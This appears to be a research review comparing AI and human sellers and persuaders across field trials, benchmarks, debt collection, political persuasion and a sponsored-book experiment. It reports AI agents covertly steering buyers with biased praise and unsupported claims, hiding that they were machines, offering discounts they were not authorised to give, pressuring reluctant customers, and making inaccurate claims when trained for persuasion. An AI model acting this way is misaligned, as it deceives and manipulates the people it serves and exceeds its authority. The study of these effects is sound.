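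If Javo earned 10.0 per cent more per visitor than no agent and 16.9 per cent more than the general-purpose agent, then the general-purpose agent earned about 6 per cent less than no agent (1.100 divided by 1.169 is 0.94). Tannenbaum never reports that comparison, although the trial collected the data for it. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests the true figure could be anywhere from 12 per cent less to no difference. It would be surprising if a capable model with a catalogue and a sales trainer's advice earned less than no agent, although an agent can lose sales, for instance by talking a customer out of a purchase.

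The 16.9 per cent difference across all visitors is more likely to be the wrong figure. Only 8 per cent of visitors wrote to either agent. The rest saw the same window and greeting in both groups, so the whole difference must come from the people who chatted. Among them, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6 per cent higher than the general-purpose agent's. If the average order was the same size, chatters would have to supply 78 per cent of the general-purpose group's revenue for the overall difference to reach 16.9 per cent.

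That is hard to believe. The trial was planned on the assumption that 2.2 per cent of all visitors would buy, and 8 per cent of those who chatted would. At those rates, chatters make about 29 per cent of purchases, so a 21.6 per cent advantage among them becomes about 6 per cent overall. An overall advantage of 16.9 per cent would also require Javo's customers to have placed orders about 30 per cent larger, and the paper doesn't report order sizes. The difference expected in the plan was only 1 to 4 per cent. If the difference were 6 per cent, the general-purpose agent would have raised revenue by 3 or 4 per cent over no agent, which is much more plausible.

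There are smaller discrepancies too. Under the plan, Javo would count as "non-inferior" to human staff, meaning not meaningfully worse, if the trial could rule out a shortfall of more than 10 per cent. The results use a stricter limit of 7 per cent. Javo passes either way, because the bottom of its margin of error is a 5 per cent shortfall. Still, a limit set in advance shouldn't change, and this change is missing from the paper's list of deviations from the plan. The paper also gives 8.2 million visitors for both the revenue result, which covers 85 sites, and the conversion result, which covers all 100.

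The comparison with human staff doesn't depend on the general-purpose agent, so the oddest numbers don't affect it. It is also consistent with Fang and colleagues' result, but it has a separate weakness.

### Who chose to chat?

The visitors who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with employees. Across the trial, 8.07 per cent of visitors who were offered Javo sent a message, compared with 5.80 per cent of those who were offered a human. Part of that gap may be due to differences between the sites, since the first figure covers all 100 sites and the second covers only the 20 with staff.

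If the gap was just as large on the 20 sites, about 28 per cent of the people who wrote to Javo would not have written to an employee. They lowered Javo's conversion rate if they had only idle questions, in which case the 11.26 per cent figure understates how well Javo sells, but raised it if they were keen buyers who didn't want to bother a person.

Tannenbaum planned to calculate how much this could matter but doesn't report the result. The published figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that everyone willing to write to an employee would also have written to Javo. Without the extra 28 per cent, Javo's conversion rate would be zero if they included all the buyers and 15.7 per cent if they included none. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range makes the close match between 11.26 and 11.20 per cent weaker evidence than it looks.

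An intention-to-treat comparison between Javo and the employees would avoid this problem. The plan included one, but it is missing from the results. The results also don't show how much the human staff added compared with no chat, although a tenth of the visitors to those 20 sites had no chat.

Based on this trial, a specialised agent that discloses that it is an AI probably sells about as well as ordinary chat staff to the people who choose to use it. A shop could still lose or gain several per cent by switching, and the trial doesn't show which.

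### What the sellers did differently

An AI coder labelled the conversations for four sales behaviours. Its labels agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 600.

| Share of engaged conversations | Javo | General-purpose agent | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
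| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo and the employees behaved much alike, and the general-purpose agent did less of each sales behaviour. Asking about needs and fitting the recommendation to them is close to what sales researchers call adaptive selling. These results are consistent with the idea that adapting helps, but they don't prove it because nobody varied the behaviours at random. Javo proposed a next step more often than the employees did but sold no more, so pushing harder to close a sale may not increase sales much.

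Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, accepts that the trial doesn't show why Javo outsold the general-purpose agent. Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant is meant to help the buyer decide, including deciding not to buy, while a shop's agent is also meant to move a suitable buyer towards a purchase. In 56 older conversations where people asked OpenAI's models about buying something, 24 of the first replies contained a recommendation and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

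Instructions can change an AI agent's sales style without improving its advice. In a pilot, Tannenbaum gave a small OpenAI model five invented shopping cases, instructing it first to be a helpful assistant and then, in a separate run, to sell. The selling version proposed a next step in all five cases and the assistant version in two, but each version clearly picked the right product in only three. Five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

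An audit of the trial's conversations found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages and 0.56 per cent of the general-purpose agent's. Auditors also read 1,000 conversations with employees, but the paper does not report the employees' error rate, so it is unclear whether Javo was more accurate than the employees, whose sales it matched.

### Presenters who couldn't answer questions

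AI sellers did much worse than human ones in a study of livestream shopping. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues followed 328 products from one fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping platform, before and after the retailer introduced animated AI presenters. Of these products, 72 had an AI presenter, 74 had a human one and 182 had none.

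Human presenters raised sales considerably, while AI presenters did only slightly better than no presenter, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet*. This small gain was not statistically significant, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper* (2025). The products were not assigned to presenters at random, so the comparison overstates the human presenters' advantage if the retailer gave them its most promising products.

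Liu and colleagues then ran a randomised experiment with an online grocer. They started with a basic cartoon-like presenter and tested improvements to its looks, its voice and how it interacted with viewers. Letting it answer questions live raised the number of products sold by 25 per cent and revenue by 86 per cent. Adding a prize draw raised them by 17 and 70 per cent respectively. A more human voice and appearance helped less, and only the presenter that answered questions well sold as much as a human.

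Revenue rose 86 per cent while the number of products sold rose 25 per cent, so revenue per product rose about 49 per cent (1.86 divided by 1.25). Either shoppers switched to more expensive groceries, in which case much of the gain came from substitution rather than extra sales, or a few very large orders inflated the total. The 25 per cent figure is the safer estimate of how many more products a shop might sell.

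An AI presenter that only recites a pitch lacks the very thing that seems to have made Fang and colleagues' chatbot useful.

### Selling to simulated customers

Field trials are slow and expensive, so researchers also test sellers on customers played by a language model. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SalesLLM, a benchmark of 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English that cover consumer goods and financial services. Each simulated customer has a personality, some needs and a set level of resistance. Half of the seller's score is a software estimate of how ready the customer was to buy by the end, and the other half is a language model's grade of the selling.

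The benchmark tests human sellers only in Chinese and only against a customer played by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Tannenbaum added two groups of 12 sellers who worked in English and earned $32 an hour plus $8 for each deal they closed. They sold to CustomerLM, a model that Su and colleagues trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations to behave like a real buyer.

| Seller | Language | Customer | Score out of 10 |
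|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, at least 1 year's experience | Chinese | GPT-4o | 6.33 |
| Best models (DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6) | Chinese | GPT-4o | 6.74 |
| Weakest model (GPT-5-nano) | Chinese | GPT-4o | 5.22 |
| Humans, 1–3 years' experience | English | CustomerLM | 6.13 |
| Humans, 5 or more years' experience | English | CustomerLM | 6.88 |
| Best general-purpose model | English | CustomerLM | 6.21 |
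| Javo | English | CustomerLM | 7.01 |

In Chinese, five of the 15 models beat the human group, though Su and colleagues stress that these were junior to intermediate sellers, not experts. Experience mattered in the English results, where the best general-purpose model was level with the less experienced sellers and well behind the veterans. Javo scored 0.13 points more than the veterans, but that difference is too small to establish that it did better. Javo's margin of error is 0.14 points, and the veterans played 200 scenarios, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, while the models played all 805.

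A high score doesn't always mean good selling. Su and colleagues found that models sometimes offered discounts they had no authority to give. Tannenbaum also tested a version of Javo that had not been trained to follow a shop's rules. It scored 7.13, slightly above the finished version, but on a separate test of following store policy it completed 58 per cent of tasks, compared with 73 per cent for the finished version.

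### Why the ranking depends on the customer

Su and colleagues tested every model with both simulated customers, GPT-4o and CustomerLM, and the rankings differed greatly. The correlation between models' scores with the two customers was 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. In Chinese, GLM-4-9B rose from eighth with GPT-4o to first with CustomerLM, while Qwen3-Max fell from fifth to fourteenth. So the human sellers might also have ranked differently with a different customer.

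Part of the reason is that GPT-4o was trained to be a helpful assistant. It is polite and easy to persuade, so it buys from mediocre sellers almost as readily as from good ones. When asked to continue real sales conversations as the customer, it also slipped into the seller's role in 17 per cent of its turns. CustomerLM did so in about 9 per cent and resisted for longer.

The two simulated customers, CustomerLM and GPT-4o, also react differently to pressure. In one follow-up test, the model Doubao went back to English-speaking customers who had already declined. It offered a limited-time discount to one who had asked for time to think, said that others were buying and warned that stock was short. CustomerLM went from polite hesitation to outright refusal, whereas GPT-4o stayed polite under this kind of pressure. A pushy seller will therefore rank too high with GPT-4o, and a firm that chose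 its agent on that basis could annoy its real customers.

The problem is even plainer in *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 13,680 conversations about Samsung phones with 12 types of reluctant buyer. A conversation counted as a sale when the simulated customer used a phrase such as "okay send the link". Between 24 and 73 per cent of conversations ended in a sale, depending on which small model generated them. The highest figure came from a model that Teja and colleagues considered unrealistically easy to convert, so it reflects the buyer's readiness to agree more than the seller's skill. The study tested no human sellers, and people took part only by rating 50 of the conversations.

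Studies that compare simulated customers with real people confirm that simulations can give inaccurate estimates of how well agents perform. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

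These were service tasks, where the customer wants the agent to succeed. Selling should be harder to simulate because a simulated buyer has no money to lose. The benchmarks can help identify weak agents before companies use them with customers, but a gap of a few tenths of a point between an AI and a group of people is poor evidence of who would sell more.

### A telephone seller copied from recordings

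In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) tried to copy good human sellers. They sampled about 1,000 recorded sales calls and studied the best ones for product facts, common objections and ways of closing a sale. They wrote these up as instructions for a Google voice model, which spoke to customers on its own.

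An actor played three scripted customers to compare the AI agent with human agents: a cooperative one, a sceptic who haggled over the price and an unhappy one with a complaint. Seven experienced evaluators scored the recordings on 22 points without being told which seller was the AI.

The AI matched the human agents at introducing itself and explaining the product. It did worse at answering objections and steering the call towards a sale, especially with the two difficult customers. Some of this was due to its instructions, which never clearly said that the goal was to book an appointment and stressed politeness so much that the AI kept letting the customer take over.

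After Kaewtawee and colleagues rewrote the model's instructions and trained it on some examples of well-handled objections, its scores for handling objections and sales drive rose by about 20 per cent. It remained slightly behind the human in the hardest scenario. The improved scores may be too high, because the team had used the evaluators' comments to fix the faults the evaluators were scoring.

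Unlike the loan calls in the 2019 telephone experiment, these calls involved no real customers or purchases, so they show how professional a call sounded but not how much it sold. Even so, the general-purpose agent in Tannenbaum's trial also fell furthest behind the employees, in relative terms, on handling objections (39 against 57 per cent). Javo, which was specially trained, had no such gap. Current models may handle objections poorly by default but well with training.

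### Staff with an AI assistant

Firms can combine AI agents with human sales staff. Wang and colleagues' livestream assistant worked beside a human presenter, and one version of Fang and colleagues' chatbot had human backup. Both combinations seemed to sell somewhat more than people alone. In both cases, the AI dealt with customers itself and took over some of the human's work.

Another approach is to give employees AI suggestions and let them decide whether to use them. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from customer service. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a study by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The company gave its agents access to AI-written reply suggestions on many different dates, and the study's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online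 Chats* check whether the agents' characteristics predicted who got access early.

With the suggestions, agents replied 22 per cent faster and sent more messages, and a language model rated those messages as more empathetic and informative. Inexperienced agents gained most. Response times fell by an estimated 70 per cent for a brand-new agent, and having the tool was equivalent to nearly five months of experience. If the same holds for selling, AI assistance would bring weak sellers closer to strong ones and do little for the best.

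The conversations closest to selling were with customers who wanted to cancel a subscription. The suggestions helped agents find out why and offer an alternative, and customers' mood improved. The article doesn't report whether more of them kept their subscriptions.

Fast replies could also backfire. When a chatbot had failed to help and handed customers to a person, a very quick reply made the customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, while slower replies improved their mood. A shop that uses a chatbot first and an AI-assisted employee second may therefore gain less from the employee's extra speed than it expects.

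Other evidence has the same limit. Fang and colleagues cite research that found support staff were about 15 per cent more productive with AI help. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of Alibaba's human chat agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions, but those agents dealt with customers who had already bought.

In a much more relevant trial, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support employees AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls. The planned outcomes include how often employees pitch a product and how often they win the sale, broken down by skill and length of service.

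## Who persuades better when the request is costly or contested?

A shopper who asks about a kettle probably wants one already. Persuasion is harder when people would rather refuse because the request costs them money, offers them little in return or goes against their beliefs. Debt collection is a good example, and lenders record exactly how much money each call recovers.

### Calls about late loan payments

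Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender whose customers are mostly under 30. The lender starts phoning borrowers on the second day after a payment was due. Employees make some of the calls and a voice agent makes the rest. The agent sorts each of the borrower's answers into one of seven categories and replies from a script, in a voice that people easily recognise as synthetic. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, before language-model agents became common.

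The lender's rules created a natural experiment. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining almost always stayed with the AI, while employees took over larger debts by day six at the latest. As with the drinks maker's revenue threshold, comparing cases just below and just above the cutoff shows the effect of having an employee call instead of the AI.

Just below the cutoff, the AI collected 4 percentage points less of the overdue amount on the first day of calls. The gap reached 9 points after about a month and was still about 5 points after a year. The first figure understates the difference between callers, because the AI also made the early calls for about 80 per cent of debts just above the cutoff. The later figures partly reflect tactics other than persuasion. From day six, employees phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues much more often than the AI did. But the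 AI called almost twice a day all year, more often than employees did in the later months.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts, with borrowers who were late for the second time. The AI called half of them on days two to five, and employees took over on day six. Employees called the other half throughout. On the first day, the AI collected 9 points less than employees, or about a third less. Neither kind of caller phoned relatives that day, so that tactic can't explain the gap.

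The gap grew to 12 points by day five. After employees took over, it shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30. A year later, borrowers who had spent those four days with the AI had still repaid 0.7 points less, a loss of about 1 per cent. They were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with a machine does lasting damage that a poor human caller doesn't. Borrowers first called at a weekend or by an inexperienced employee also paid less at first (by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively), but caught up within days. This is weak support because the AI's first-day shortfall was at least six times as large. About 8 per cent of the AI's shortfall remained after a year. If the same share of the weekend shortfall remained, it would be about 0.1 points, probably too little for the study to detect. The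 researchers accept that an equally ineffective human might do the same harm.

Employees also cost more. Once their pay was subtracted, the difference on small debts was no longer clear after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by the amount overdue, the AI was still slightly worse value after a year.

### Do promises to a machine bind less?

Human and AI callers both try to get borrowers to promise to pay by a deadline. People generally dislike breaking promises, but Choi and colleagues think people mind less when they made the promise to a machine.

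The evidence comes from the first call each borrower answered on the first day. About 44 per cent of borrowers who spoke to the AI promised to pay, compared with about 65 per cent of those who spoke to an employee. Among those who spoke to an employee, borrowers who promised were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. The difference was only 13 points among those who spoke to the AI. Employees accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI asked for payment the same day, so one would have expected the AI to show the larger difference.

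By a rough calculation from these figures, just under half of the employees' lead in same-day payment comes from the AI getting weaker promises, and about a sixth from it getting fewer. The rest is a difference in payment among borrowers who promised nothing.

These comparisons don't prove that promises cause payment, since borrowers decide whether to make one. Some calls were also mislabeled. A research assistant read transcripts of 100 calls that the AI had recorded as containing a promise, and only 84 did. Correcting for such errors raises the AI's 13 points to about 16, still well below 25.

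The AI may also have been bad at conversation. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, 19 seconds shorter than employees' calls. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it within the first ten seconds than on an employee, so they don't seem to have refused to talk to a machine. But a script with seven categories left little room to discuss a borrower's problems, and some borrowers may have promised to pay just to end the call. Software upgrades, mainly to the AI's speech recognition and understanding, raised its collections over the first five days by 3 points, about a quarter of the average gap. A modern agent might therefore do better, even with borrowers who know it is a machine.

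### Collectors that did not say they were machines

In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues found that AI can also collect more than employees do. They ran two randomised field experiments with a loan collection firm, using AI agents that didn't disclose that they were machines and were told which emotion to display. When the emotion suited the case (positive for minor delays, negative for repeated ones), the AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than human workers. When the emotion didn't suit the case, the AI did worse than they did. Fang and colleagues attribute both results to the AI displaying the required emotion more accurately than employees, even when that emotion was wrong for the borrower.

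| | Choi and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could borrowers tell that it was a machine? | Easily, from its voice | It did not tell them |
| What the AI said | The same scripts, however late the payment | Speech with a prescribed emotion |
| Borrowers | Early in a second late payment (randomised experiment) | Minor delays and repeated delays |
| Human callers | Paid partly by results and free to depart from templates | Less accurate at displaying the prescribed emotion |
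| AI compared with humans | 33% less on the first day | 49–94% more with a suitable emotion, less with an unsuitable one |

Much of the conflict probably stems from whether borrowers could tell that the caller was a machine. Borrowers who think a person is calling have no reason to treat a promise as one made to a machine. The 2019 loan-renewal experiment, which shares two researchers with this one, fits that explanation. Its bot sold as well as proficient workers when customers weren't told it was a bot, but telling them early eliminated most of its sales.

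Hiding that the caller is an AI isn't enough, though. The AI agents in Fang and colleagues' experiments were never identified as AI, yet they did worse than employees when they used the wrong emotion. Suiting the call to the borrower therefore mattered too, and the other study used the same scripts however late the payment was.

The size of the percentages may also depend on when the researchers counted. On the first day of Choi and colleagues' experiment, employees collected about 50 per cent more than the AI, which matches the lower end of the 49 to 94 per cent range. But even on the small debts that the AI kept all year, its shortfall ended at about 5 per cent. Many borrowers pay eventually, so a caller who gets them to pay sooner looks far more effective after a few days than after a year.

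To separate these explanations, a lender would have to vary disclosure and emotion independently in one experiment. Hiding that the agent is a machine would now generally be unlawful in the European Union, so the result for a recognisable machine is more relevant there.

### Changing people's minds

Many more studies compare AI and human persuaders on opinions than on payments. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. AI changed people's intentions less than humans did, but its effects on attitudes and actual behaviour were not significantly different. The paper came out in August 2023, so it provides little evidence about today's language models.

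*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only direct comparisons between language models and people. It drew 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference (Hedges' g) was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, which is indistinguishable from zero. At that size, a person who dealt with the AI has about a 50.6 per cent chance of being more persuaded than a person who dealt with the human.

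That average combines very different tests. Seven of the 12 estimates come from single written messages rather than conversations, and five involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues report that the model, the format and the topic together explain most of that variation, but with only 12 estimates, this result could easily be luck. The average therefore doesn't show that a current model and a skilled person would be equally persuasive in conversation.

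Only one of the 12 estimates measured behaviour. It comes from an experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers while a chat partner argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Human partners earned money when they persuaded the quiz taker.

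In 67.5 per cent of cases, quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. The model's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one. Like the sponsored-choice rate, these totals include people who would have picked that answer anyway, but the two groups can still be compared. Believing a false argument cost the quiz takers money, so the quiz resembles a bad purchase more than an opinion survey does. The model became less persuasive with repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. An agent that misleads shoppers might lose influence over those who return.

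### What makes a language model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, they measured how much more people agreed with a statement after a persuasive conversation than a control group did without one.

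Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. In the more successful method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Better instructions made models up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

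Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave the models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. The result suggests that a customer profile adds little, but it doesn't show that listening adds little, because the models without the extra data could still respond to whatever people said in the conversation. Information about the customer may also matter more in adaptive selling. A person's age may not help much with an argument about housing policy, but a seller who learns that a washing machine will stand next to a baby's bedroom can recommend a different machine.

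The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford still considers the findings good news because the models persuaded with evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. He also expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them. The waning influence in the quiz experiment gives that expectation some support, but a later set of experiments is less encouraging.

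### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

The later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants discussed British policy by text and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader shifted agreement compared with a neutral chat.

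| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, so Stafford's safeguard may not work within a single conversation.

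In another of the experiments, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, tried to persuade participants to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus they had earned in the study. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is well established (11p to 18p). When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of earlier conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

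This doesn't contradict the result on debt collection. People could give at most £1, and they decided straight after the chat, so they had no promise to keep. Nobody had told them that their partner was a machine, and a current language model can hold a much better conversation than a scripted voice bot. The canvassers also had to compose every message during the chat, without pasting in prepared answers. The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to give small sums by text, but it provides little evidence about large sums or spoken requests.

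### Changed opinions and costly actions

An agent that changes more opinions won't necessarily get more people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on a separate website, using their name and email address. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The study had no human persuaders for comparison.

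The instruction to provide facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a version that could combine seven strategies, such as stirring emotion or helping people plan when and how to act, raised it by 23.7. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was close to zero, at 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate link could easily go unnoticed, so the opposite rankings of the fact-based approach are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

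Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had.

### What carries over to buying

Buying something, like signing something, requires a person to act and not just hold an opinion. If the same pattern holds in shops, a sales agent mostly affects people who already lean towards buying, by helping them take the last step. Some of the purchases it gains would then have happened later without it.

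The AI's advantage in volume probably carries over only partly to sales. Long, instant answers may help a customer compare five insurance policies, but a customer who asks whether a charger fits her sockets needs one correct fact rather than 37, and she isn't paid to keep reading for 14 minutes. This may be one reason AI shifted opinions almost twice as far as professional canvassers did, while AI shop agents have only roughly matched live-chat staff in sales. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, whom they didn't test, might do better against AI than the human persuaders they tested.

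When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Such fading matters less to a shop than to a political campaign, because the shop has already been paid, while the campaign needs people to keep their new opinion until the election. A subscription that customers can cancel every month is more like the campaign.

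The AI's weakness at getting people to keep promises matters most when customers agree first and pay later. The debt study is therefore a reason for caution when a customer accepts an offer by phone, books a viewing or says she will send a deposit on Friday. It gives no reason to expect an agent to sell less at an online checkout, where the customer pays immediately. When payment comes later, an agent could get as many people to agree as a human seller does and still bring in less money, so a firm testing one for such sales should count deposits and kept appointments rather than acceptances.

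## Can a shopping assistant steer buyers to sponsored products?

When a shopper has already decided to buy a book, the seller only has to influence which one she picks. The seller may have good reason to do so, because publishers pay for promotion and some titles earn a better margin. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most thorough test so far of whether an AI agent can redirect choices this way.

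### Five versions of one bookshop

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each picked one book, which they expected to receive free, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups chatted with an agent that ran on a randomly chosen model: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. For each request, the agent retrieved the five best-matching books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that people could swipe through.

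The first agent put the sponsored book at the front of the row and used the catalogue's description for every book. The second also had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third had the same instructions, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

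| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed steering | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after learning the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2* |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
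| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | about −5 |

(The asterisk marks a change that chance could easily explain.)

Giving sponsored books a better position had little effect by itself. Moving shoppers from search to a neutral chat agent also made no significant difference. Telling the agent to persuade shoppers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with chat placement alone, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 43 points. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

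Dividing the 34.4-point rise by the 73.2 per cent who chose an unsponsored book under chat placement gives a persuasion rate of 47 per cent. So of every 100 people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book, the agent moved about 47 to a sponsored one. The chatbot that Fang and colleagues tested persuaded 1.4 of every 100 customers who would not otherwise have bought. The settings differ a lot, since the readers had to choose a book while Fang's customers could leave without buying. Still, the gap is so wide that changing which product people choose is probably much easier than getting them to buy at all.

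### Who noticed?

Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the openly persuasive but unlabelled agent said afterwards that they had noticed any bias or promotion. This figure overstates how many detected the persuasion, because 11 or 12 per cent said the same in the groups where sponsored books were promoted only by better placement. Those who suspected the persuasive agent usually knew what it was promoting, and on average 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

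Salvi and colleagues combine the two steps into one accuracy score, counting everyone who noticed nothing as zero. The score was 17.9 per cent for the persuasive agent, 35.1 per cent with labels and 9.5 per cent when the agent hid its intent.

When the agent hid its intent, 40.7 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, about 20 percentage points fewer than when it was free to persuade as it liked. But these people were not significantly more likely to be suspicious than those in the placement groups.

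Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, a difference Salvi and colleagues report as not significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a useful effect remains possible. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate studies about two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The assistant clearly still steered buyers when labels were shown, though the labels may have weakened the effect.

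Only 39.9 per cent of the people who got the warning said they had noticed any steering. Some probably ignored the warning, and others may not have thought of openly labelled promotion as bias.

### Did people want the books they chose?

Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so how often they chose sponsored books doesn't by itself show whether persuasion makes people want to buy. A better measure is how often they kept the book when offered a dollar instead. That rate didn't differ significantly between any two groups after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

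There is a hint of an increase, though. All three persuasive agents had higher keep rates than both placement versions, averaging 38 per cent compared with 32 per cent. A rough margin of error for that gap is 2 to 11 points. The comparison was unplanned and mixes the two studies, so the increase needs another test before it can be treated as a finding.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the agents genuinely convinced people, because people stood by the books they had been steered to. A more modest explanation is that few people cared much about any of the books, so they had little reason to resist a suggestion or regret following it. The books' average price was over $7, but nearly two thirds of people gave theirs up for $1, and in a pilot almost everyone did so for $2.

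The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. About one in seven of those who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive agent now took the dollar instead. Fewer people also kept their book after using the neutral agent, which had only shown the sponsored book first, but the number hardly changed among those who had used search. People may resent promotion more when it comes from an agent they have talked to. But the explanation they read described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which may have prompted some to reconsider.

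### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

Salvi and colleagues had three language models check every book description for eleven persuasion tactics, after testing the method against human coders. The persuasive agent used superlatives or emotional praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. It also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points), made plausible claims about their reception that the catalogue did not support (43 points), and cited their popularity (33 points). Provably false claims were rare, and were 3 points more common for sponsored books.

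The agent attached caveats or warnings to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. If a reader asked for a slow-burning crime novel, such an agent might write a warm paragraph about the sponsored title and dismiss a better match as "a police procedural, though some readers find it slow".

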